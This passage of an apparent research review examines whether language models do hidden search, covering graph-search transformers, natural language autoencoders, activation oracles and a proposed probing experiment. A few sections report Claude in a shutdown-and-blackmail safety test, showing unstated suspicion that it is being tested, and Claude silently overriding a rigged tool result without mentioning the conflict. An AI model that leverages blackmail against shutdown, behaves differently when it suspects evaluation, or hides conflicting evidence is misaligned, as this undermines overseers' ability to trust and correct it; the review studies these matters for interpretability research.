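2. It extends each piece, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, usually in a straight line until it has to turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The connections that extend a path also carry these numbers back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets another route emerge.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

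To test the last step, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both were active at first, but a slight advantage for one grew until the other disappeared. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network represents alternatives and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

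The network's evaluation of routes is less complete. The numbers in the channels reflect whether a route works, because targets add to them and obstacles subtract. But they don't reflect how long the route is, even though the network lost 0.1 points for every step in training. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

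Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Under the stricter definition of search, the network has the candidates and the selection, but only a crude kind of value. It also differs from textbook search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that extra computing time raises the network's success rate, but that the time the network takes does not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, must examine.

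### Working backwards through a tree

Transformers that find paths through graphs are closer to language models, because they read a list of tokens and produce the next one. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model on trees with 16 nodes. The prompt listed the links in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the node at the top. The model had to write the path from the top to the goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of new trees.

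Suppose a smaller tree has these links:

A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, C→G, F→H

The goal is H and the path starts at A. To write the next node, the model has to find out whether H lies below B or below C. It works backwards:

1. **Layer 1** copies the first node of each link to the position of the second, so the position of H in "F→H" now holds both F and H. It also copies the goal, H, to the last position of the prompt.
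2. **Layer 2** looks for the link that ends in H, finds F→H, and adds F to the last position.
3. **Layer 3** looks for the link that ends in F and adds C.
4. **Layer 4** looks for the link that ends in C and adds A. The path has now reached its starting point, and the model writes C.

The first layer only prepares the links, so a six-layer model can climb five of them this way. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced an attention head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. If the head only passes on this node, the swap should make no difference. On paths of up to five links, the model performed almost as well as before.

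For longer paths, the model uses other positions in the prompt, such as commas, as working memory, where it builds pieces of the path in parallel. It then joins pieces that overlap. For example, if the last position holds the path from H up to C, and a comma holds a path from C up to some higher node, the model can join them. Replacing the activations at these positions made predictions worse for longer paths but hardly affected short ones. In difficult cases, the model also uses a shortcut, favouring children of the current node that have children of their own, because a node without children is unlikely to be on the path.

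This is one of the most complete accounts of multi-step computation in a transformer, but it does not show the model evaluating options and selecting one. Each node in a tree has at most one parent, so a model that climbs from the goal has only one path to follow. It finds the right branch below A without examining the wrong one. The model doesn't have to represent B as a candidate, give it a value or reject it, though a programmer might still call the whole procedure a search.

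### Graphs with real alternatives

In a general graph, a node can have several parents, so working backwards may still require choosing between them. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs with one-way links that never form a loop. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next node on a path between them.

In graphs made by linking nodes at random, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on these graphs did badly when the goal was farther away. The researchers therefore designed a "balanced" training set, in which long and short searches were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer model trained on this set was almost perfect on every kind of graph they tested. When they limited its training to 12 steps of look-ahead, it succeeded at 13 and 14 steps but not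 at longer searches.

The successful models stored a set of reachable nodes at each node's position, and each layer merged these sets. If node 1 can reach node 3, and node 3 can reach node 5, a merge records that node 1 can reach node 5. The sets can double in size at every layer, so a few layers can cover a long path. The researchers found this procedure in almost all the examples they analysed, but not in an untrained model.

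This could be a simple form of evaluate-and-select. The start node's neighbours are the candidates, and each gets a yes or no depending on whether its set contains the goal. However, an example counted as explained if the merges along the correct path could be traced. The analysis did not show that the model also worked out where the wrong neighbours led and rejected them for that reason.

As the graphs grew, the share of training attempts that succeeded with a fixed eight-layer model fell almost to zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models did not reliably need less training to find the solution. Letting the model write out its search made the task easier, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues take these results as a sign that greater scale will not give transformers robust search. Their models were tiny, though, with as few as 16 numbers in some of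 their vectors, and they accept that much larger models or a better order of training examples might succeed.

The choice of training graphs may be part of the problem. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can tell which nodes are connected in graphs up to $3^L$ links across (9 for two layers). Training on graphs within this limit pushes the model towards an exact method, while training on larger graphs pushes it towards a shortcut based on how many links each node has. Standard transformers also learned the exact method when the researchers kept the training graphs within the limit. But this limit cannot easily explain the failures in the eight-layer models, because eight rounds of doubling could in theory cover more than 200 steps.

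### How deep a plan can models discover?

Many training sets contain both easy and hard problems, so a model can learn a short search first and then extend it. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed this help. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model had to name the first node of the branch that ended in the goal. All the branches look alike near the centre, so it can do better than guessing only by tracing the whole branch. The researchers trained each model on branches of a single length and gave it only the final answer to learn from. The depth in this table is the number of nodes in a branch:

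| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth at which it beat guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Training from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are generous, because a model only had to do detectably better than chance at one of five branch counts. Even so, the gap between the first two rows is small given the huge difference in model size. Larger models were much better at handling many branches, but only slightly better at long ones.

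The length of branch a model can handle depends on how it was trained. Large models trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing. After training on branches of five, the best models could handle up to eight, so they could evidently carry out a longer plan than they could discover. Models taught to write out the backward path could solve graphs with 20 steps after 20 training updates.

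Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4 further, so its true limit may be higher than seven, and newer models may do better. The task is also artificial. But the results fit those for latent chains of facts, where models also managed only a few steps without writing them out.

Even success on this task would not show that the model evaluates candidates and selects one. In the small transformer, attention in successful runs with three or more branches was concentrated on the path from the goal back to the centre, much as in the tree. With two branches, attention was split evenly between them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may then follow one branch and, if it doesn't find the goal, choose the other by elimination. That would involve rejecting a candidate after checking it, but they inferred this strategy from the attention pattern and did not test it.

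### What a mathematical construction adds

Perhaps transformers fail at deep plans because they have too few layers. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, rule this out as a general explanation. They study depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then goes back and tries another. In their setting, the model writes down each node it visits. They prove that two layers are enough to carry out this written search efficiently, and that further layers let the model look ahead before it chooses a branch. With $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, the model can look ahead

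$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. Three layers give 2 steps, five give 5, eight give 33 and ten give 129.

The horizon grows this fast because each extra layer combines the results of earlier layers, as in path merging. If each node's vector lists the nodes reachable within four steps, one more layer can combine these lists to cover eight. Adding numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, saves steps in the same way.

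A construction of this kind shows that suitable weights exist. The small eight-layer transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* discovered plans of only three steps, while the formula allows 33. The two tasks and architectures differ in detail, but a gap this large suggests that the obstacle is training, not the number of layers.

The construction doesn't show that any trained language model contains such weights. It reserves a separate entry in its vectors for each node of the graph and does nothing but search, whereas a language model has to fit any search routine in among everything else it has learned, and its prompts are rarely tidy lists of links. Ma and Sojoudi do prove that training can find a depth-first search, but only for two-layer models with carefully chosen training data, not for the deeper models with the long horizons. The proof therefore removes one argument against hidden search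 in language models but is not evidence for it.

### Alternatives that a language model does not write

Researchers seldom know what a candidate would look like in a language model's activations. *Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids having to specify this by comparing different parts of the model's computation. It uses these comparisons to study how far ahead the model looks and whether it keeps several continuations open.

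The raw activations contain far too many numbers for such a comparison, so the researchers first compress them. An auxiliary network takes the activations from a chosen set of layers and positions and replaces them with one code from a fixed list. A second network tries to rebuild the activations from the code, which trains the first to keep the most important differences. Each prompt then has one code for its early computation, say $a$, and another for some other part of the computation, say $b$. The researchers count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

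$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose there are two codes on each side, all equally common. If the first code always determines the second, the mutual information is 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). If the codes match three times out of four, it is about 0.19 bits, and if they match half the time, it is zero. The mutual information also depends on how many codes the researchers allow, so they compare results only within one experiment.

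The paper reports that when a task has more than one correct continuation, the model's internal states keep information about correct ones it does not write. How much they keep depends on the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model.

A model that searches would need something like this, since it cannot compare two routes if it represents only one. But the same result can have simpler causes. Suppose a prompt describes a map with two good routes from a station to a museum, one over a bridge and one through a park, and the model writes the route over the bridge. Its activations may still contain information about the park because the prompt describes it.

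A second reason is that ordinary prediction requires a model to represent alternatives. In training, some texts with a similar map would continue with the bridge and others with the park. A model that predicts well has to give both some probability, and so represent both in some form. It can do this without working out how long either route is. If it then picks the bridge because that word is slightly more likely, or because the sampling step draws it, the park was an available alternative that the model never evaluated.

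The measure also cannot show what the information does. Two codes can vary together because one part of the computation influences the other, or because both depend on the same prompt. The result is also an average over many prompts, so it doesn't show what happened in any single answer. The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude did affect what it wrote, but researchers found no value assigned to either word.

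To match the Sokoban result, researchers would have to find a separate value inside the model for each route to the museum, such as the route's length, and show that altering that value changes which route the model chooses.

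## Can a hidden explanation be read out in words?

A probe for the length of each route to the museum works only if a researcher has thought to look for lengths. Researchers could learn more from a tool that turned activations into ordinary sentences without anyone choosing the topic beforehand. Such tools now exist, but their output is fluent and often informative, which makes it hard to tell which parts are based on the activation and which are made up.

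### A round trip through text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstructor's attempt, training reduces the average of

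$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours the ones that lead to better reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. The tool starts out imitating guesses about a model's thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

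The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the tool's squared error with the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the average guess has a squared error of 10 and the tool has a squared error of 3, the tool scores 0.7. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that does no better than the average guess scores 0. The tools for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

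### What the descriptions showed in Claude

When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the line break in the carrot couplet, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as a likely ending. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common as endings. The result adds to the earlier causal evidence on couplets, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", so adding the difference may just have promoted that word.

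A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Claude with the resulting difference vector. Claude gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. They conclude that the descriptions had captured a belief that the choice depended on.

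Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a weaker reading in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that this part of the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

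In the most relevant case for hidden computation, a user gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to run some code, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and relied on it. A trace through sparse features, like the one for Dallas and Austin, supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while Claude read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's output did. The agreement between two different methods is good evidence that Claude had computed the answer in advance, but it doesn't show that Claude had also prepared an explanation.

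### Beliefs that Claude did not state

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which would make blackmail possible. In one transcript, Claude chose not to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But a description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

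Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, where Claude never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations.

Nobody can observe directly whether Claude believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. The measure rose when they steered Claude towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered away from it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-sounding prompts would respond to these changes in the same way. The checks show that the descriptions reflect a real difference between tests and ordinary use,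 but "Claude believes this is a test" is only one possible explanation for that difference.

The percentages also depend on an arbitrary counting rule. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness of being tested if the description of any one of those tokens referred to a test. In the blackmail test, this rule detected awareness less often than Claude stated it in its text, partly because the sample could miss the few sentences where Claude did so.

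The descriptions often make false claims about the text, and the rate of these errors did not fall during training. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm findings by other means. A reader can check a quotation against the prompt, but not a claim that the model used a particular step of reasoning.

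### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher might insert several activations from a conversation into the oracle and ask what the model's goal is. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after the activations they received.

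They then tested the oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word did not appear in the prompt, so the oracles must have recovered it from the activations.

Oracles are convenient when a researcher knows what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles gave confident answers that were made up. Asking whether a model compared three hotels can lead the oracle to describe a comparison. A natural language autoencoder isn't asked a question, so a comparison mentioned in its output would be stronger evidence that the model made one.

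Both tools can also recover the model's input text from the activation and then reason about that text themselves. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound. An oracle that recovers the hotel prices could add up the totals itself, even if the original model never did.

### Mathematics answered in one step

Competition mathematics makes this problem easier to study because solutions have specific steps. A 2026 evaluation on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, tested autoencoders for three open models: Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Each model received about 600 problems from American middle-school contests and 300 from Hungarian high-school contests. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and five copies of the problem, and the model had to answer immediately. The researchers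 then used the autoencoder to describe the activation at the last token before the answer.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description, and the researchers used the median grade. They asked whether it revealed the answer, the method, the intermediate values and a coherent path to the answer. The descriptions for Qwen were almost useless. The results for the other two models on the 123 easiest problems were:

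| What the description contained | Gemma, 45 correct answers | Gemma, 78 wrong answers | Llama, 45 correct answers | Llama, 78 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, possibly among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly favoured | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something resembling a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

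One of the best descriptions came from a question about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the correct answer, 2, but also 1.5, which has nothing to do with the problem. Many descriptions listed several numbers like this, so a reader who already knew the solution could pick out the useful ones and overlook the rest.

The reconstruction errors help explain why the details were unreliable. For Qwen, always guessing the average activation over the maths problems gave a smaller error than the autoencoder did. The researchers also took a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys and changed only the price. Within these variants, the average was a better guess than the autoencoder's output for all three models.

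A tool can do well on ordinary text and still fail this test, because activations for variants of one problem are much more alike than activations for ordinary text. Suppose the tool's squared error is 3 in both settings. If always guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 10 on ordinary text, the tool explains 1 − 3/10, or 70%, of the variance. If the same guess gives an error of 1 on the soup problems, the tool's score is 1 − 3/1, or −2. Gemma's autoencoder did respond to changes in the price, but its errors were larger than the differences between the problems.

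There may also have been little reasoning to read, because some answers may have formed only after the layer that the autoencoder described. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through each model. In tentative tests on Gemma, simple probes at that layer predicted the first token of the answer no better than always guessing "1", while probes at the last layer were about 80% accurate.

### Reading a solution or inventing one

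The main objection to these results is that the verbaliser may add reasoning that was not in the activation. If it can decode from the activation that the problem is about a slope and that the answer will probably be 2, it can generate the formula itself. The description would then look the same whether or not Gemma had used the formula.

To test this, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent descriptions from the problem statements alone, without the activations, and gave it ten examples to show the style. A single invented description usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten led to one that was as good. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the steps in a description came from the model. Real descriptions may do better than a single invented one because they contain extra information, or just because the verbaliser had learned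 what kind of description works best with its reconstructor.

The researchers also tried an activation oracle on Qwen3-8B. When it could read the activations over the text of the problem, it wrote convincing solutions that reached the right answer. The oracle seemed to do so just as often when Qwen got the problem badly wrong, so it was probably solving the problem itself. In other cases, it solved a different problem. One question asked for the smallest number of teams of at most eight that 128 students could form. Qwen correctly answered 16, while the oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight to get four groups.

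Errors should be useful here because an unusual mistake is harder to guess than a correct method. Only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers on the full set had a description that identified a mistake with reasonable confidence. One problem asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and the smallest of these is 561.

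This description may be a guess rather than a real view of Gemma's error, because Claude Opus could guess the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. When the researchers edited the mistake out of the description and steered with the difference, Gemma answered 6. But among 65 problems that looked suitable for such corrections, vectors from the problem's own description corrected 11, and vectors from another problem corrected 10. Almost any disturbance of this kind seems to have given Gemma another chance to get the answer right.

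The large gap between correct and wrong answers in the table fits both explanations. Gemma may have reasoned its way to the correct answers and guessed the wrong ones. But it is also easier to invent steps that lead to a correct answer than steps that lead to a particular wrong one.

The descriptions often garbled the problem, sometimes keeping little more than its general type. This suggests that some of the reasoning is real, because a verbaliser with so little information about the question would be unlikely to invent correct intermediate values. However, it may have recovered more of the question than it wrote down.

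More training does not reliably help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B and counted the descriptions that mentioned a plausible method. The count rose early in training and then fell, while the reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that a description has limited space and that training fills it with whatever helps the reconstructor most. Rewarding true claims about the text in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

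Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. Under almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays themselves. The activations apparently contained information about the writer that the model could not report when asked directly. This supports using autoencoders to find hidden facts, but a writer's native language is much simpler than a chain of reasons.

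### Training a model to explain itself

A model might describe its own activations better than a separate tool could. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to explain its own internal workings better than other models can, which they call "privileged access". They trained models to answer three kinds of question: what a given feature responds to, how patching an activation would change the output, and how removing a hint from the prompt would change the answer. They got the correct answers from existing interpretability methods and direct experiments.

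For the last two tasks, the researchers compared how well different models could explain Qwen3-8B:

| Explaining model | Exactly right about patching | Exactly right about removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. After training, it explained itself better than Llama could.

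This advantage doesn't necessarily mean that the model retains a record of how it reached an answer. To predict the effect of removing a hint, a trained copy of Qwen could answer the question again without the hint. It would tend to give the same answer as the original Qwen because their weights are nearly the same, while Llama might answer differently.

The advantage also extends to closely related models. The older Llama-3-8B described features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as that model did itself, with scores of 77.0 and 76.2. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when it started with an adapter that translated the smaller model's activations into its own format. Li and colleagues link success to how similar the models' activations are. A study by Song and colleagues, cited in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is less favourable. In it, models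 predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, no better than they predicted other models'.

### A word that the model did not choose

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested more directly whether a model's report draws on its earlier activations. The researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They then replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude usually replied that the word was an accident.

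In a second version, the researchers added a vector for the concept of bread to Claude's activations while it read the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared in its reply. Claude Opus 4.1 was then much more likely to accept that it had intended the word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the layers.

Two controls make this convincing. A vector for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone was not responsible. Adding the right vector after the reply, while Claude read the question about it, did not work either. Claude must therefore have consulted something in its earlier activations, instead of only rereading the text and judging whether "bread" was a likely reply. The paper suggests a fairly simple mechanism: the model checks whether the word it produced matches what it had been about to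 say.

When Claude accepted the word, it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case it then backed away from that reason as too strange. The true cause was the researchers' vector, which Claude's explanation did not mention. So a model can use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something and still make up the reason. The effect was smaller in most other Claude models, and the experiment used an artificial intervention and very few forms of prompt.

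### What a readout must pass

Suppose an autoencoder describes a model's activation just before the model recommends hotel B, and the description includes "B is cheapest because the taxi costs only £5". This might be a precomputed explanation, but the description would have to pass several tests before we could treat it as one.

**A verbal readout of a model's internals should reveal more than the conversation does.** In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min", but almost never did so after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Opus predicted such effects no better with autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse features than with the conversation alone.

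**The description should connect the reason to the answer.** Mentioning both the taxi and hotel B does not show that one led to the other. In the same study, the descriptions nearly always mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

**The description's details should matter.** Changing "taxi" to "room" in the description, for example, should make the reconstruction worse. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released autoencoder's reconstructor to compare descriptions. The real description scored higher than one of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy of itself with one false claim in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the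 Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions for Qwen 2.5 and found that only about 2% clearly affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is present.

**A different reconstructor should be able to use the description.** Using artificial data where the truth was known, Dingeto found that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried useful information. A separately trained reconstructor mostly could not use these codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in Claude's autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction.

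**Changing the reason should change what the model writes.** An explanation counts as precomputed only if it meets this condition. To test it, one could steer the model with an edited description and check that vectors from unrelated questions don't have the same effect. The couplet experiment changed a rhyme and the reward experiment changed a number, but neither tested whether an edited description changes the reasons a model gives.

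## What experiment would separate hidden search from its rivals?

The key test for hidden search is to change the model's internal value for one candidate. This requires a task in which the model must compute a value for each candidate and the researcher knows what every value should be.

### A simple comparison task

An informal experiment on the LessWrong forum used a task like this with two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each model read a lettered list of pairs, and each pair contained an index and a short list of digits. A pair's value is the digit its index points to, counting from 0. In (2, [3, 2, 1]), for example, index 2 points to the third digit, so the value is 1. The models had to name the pair with the highest value under three conditions:

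- They explained their working and then answered.
- They read the instructions, then the pairs, and answered with a single letter.
- They read the pairs, then the instructions, and answered with a single letter.

When the instructions come last, the model has already read the pairs, so it has only a few tokens to find and compare all the values.

Both models did best when they wrote out their working. GPT-3.5-turbo failed in both single-letter conditions. GPT-4-turbo had some success when the instructions came first but none when they came last. A commenter saw a similar benefit from putting the instructions first when GPT-3.5-turbo had to apply a permutation repeatedly.

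GPT-4-turbo's failure with the instructions last is weak evidence about search. In that format, it had almost as much trouble finding the value of a single pair, and a model that cannot find the values cannot compare them. Its partial success with the instructions first is also ambiguous. In the three-pair examples that accompany the results, every list is a shuffled 1, 2, 3 and the winning value is always 3, so a model could look for the pair whose index points to a 3 without comparing any pairs.

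### Ruling out shortcuts

The protocol described from here on is a proposal, not a published experiment. It adapts the same task for a model whose activations researchers can read and edit. The instructions come first, the model answers with one letter, and the digits range from 0 to 9. One item might be:

- A: (1, [9, 3, 1])
- B: (2, [1, 2, 8])
- C: (0, [5, 9, 2])

The values are 3, 8 and 5, so the answer is B. A model that picks the list with the largest digit anywhere in it would choose A or C, because both contain a 9. A model that wrongly counts from 1 would take A's value to be 9 and choose A.

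This item still allows other shortcuts. B has the highest index and is the only pair whose index points to the largest digit in its own list. To rule these shortcuts out, a researcher could change A to (1, [9, 7, 1]) and B to (2, [1, 2, 4]). The values are then 7, 4 and 5, so A is the correct answer, but both shortcuts still lead to B. The full set of items should also vary the winning letter, index and value independently.

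### Checking that the model can find the values

Before looking inside the network, the researcher should ask for the value of each pair separately, again with an immediate answer. Suppose the model gets each value right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It will then have all three right in

$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

or about 73% of items. If it also compares them perfectly, it should choose the correct letter at least 73% of the time. The true figure would be a bit higher, because a misread value does not always change the winner. Guessing would give 33%.

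A model that finds 90% of the values but chooses the right letter 40% of the time probably has trouble comparing them. If a model finds each value only half the time, it will have all three right in 13% of items, and we could learn little from a low score about whether it can compare them.

### Finding the values inside the network

A good place to look for a pair's value is its closing bracket, because the model has read both the index and the digits by then. The researcher can train a probe at each layer to predict the value from the residual stream at that token.

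However, the activation there may also contain the index and all three digits, and a powerful probe could use them to find the value itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure what a probe contributes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising the labels. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity". For predicting parts of speech, they found:

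| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real task, but much of the more complex one's accuracy could have come from memorising. This is a good reason to start with linear probes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels can create a trivial task that is unlike real language and best solved by pure memorisation. With the digit task, the main risk is that the probe does the lookup itself, since the researcher can test for memorisation by using lists the probe has never seen. A more suitable control would train the same kind of probe to predict the digit after the requested one, wrapping round at the end of the list. For pair C, that digit is 9 instead of 5. Finding either digit takes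 the same kind of lookup, but only the requested one helps answer the question. If a linear probe predicts the requested digit much better, the model has probably done the lookup.

A probe might also rely on a pair's place in the list, for instance if high values are more common at C. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checked for a similar problem by shuffling the true labels among activations from the same position and retraining the probes. The probes trained on unshuffled labels had a higher AUC, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

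Even a good value probe may be too imprecise to show which candidate wins. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used probes to estimate two numbers and compared the estimates. When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, the comparisons were no better than chance. Probes trained to predict directly which number was larger generally did better, and much better in four of the seven open models. So a noisy value probe doesn't show that the model's own values are noisy. Even when a probe is accurate, the model may not use the information the probe reads. For example, a probe can find rhyme information at the line break of a couplet that the model doesn't use.

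### Swapping the values

Activation patching can show whether the model uses a value. In an interchange intervention, the researcher swaps part of the model's activations for those from a donor prompt and compares the new answer with the one the proposed algorithm predicts after the same change. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment, in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. When they copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3 instead of 10. The swap changed which position the model treated as holding the larger number, rather than transferring the number 60, and the model then took the number at that position from the prompt.

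They also traced the comparison itself:

1. The model represents the size of each number along a single direction.
2. An attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second.
3. Neurons in one layer compare the two sizes within narrow ranges.
4. Neurons in the next layer combine these results into an overall verdict.

Freezing 12 of these neurons made swaps much less effective. With three numbers, the model seems to record at each number whether that number is the largest so far. The effects were weaker in this case, so the researchers measured shifts in the model's scores for the possible answers instead of counting changed answers.

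This is good evidence that a pretrained language model can represent candidates' values separately and choose by comparing them. But the candidates were plain numbers, so the model did not have to evaluate them first. The digit task is a better test of hidden search because the value depends on a lookup.

Copying the whole activation at C's closing bracket could bring over C's index and digits as well as its value, which would be much like changing the prompt. A method called distributed alignment search can make a narrower swap. It learns a rotation of the activation that collects one variable, here the value, into a few coordinates, and swaps only those. The donors for each value should use many different lists and indices, so that they have only the value in common.

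The choice of donor also matters because a model might attach a "winner" mark to a pair, and the swap could carry this mark instead of the value. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found such marks in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model when the question came before the list. The model had to select an item of a given type, such as a fruit. The researchers replaced the activations at every item with activations from other prompts, chosen so that only one item had been a correct answer in its own prompt. They also replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that asked a different question. When they did this in the early to middle layers, the model consistently chose the marked item, although that item fitted neither question.

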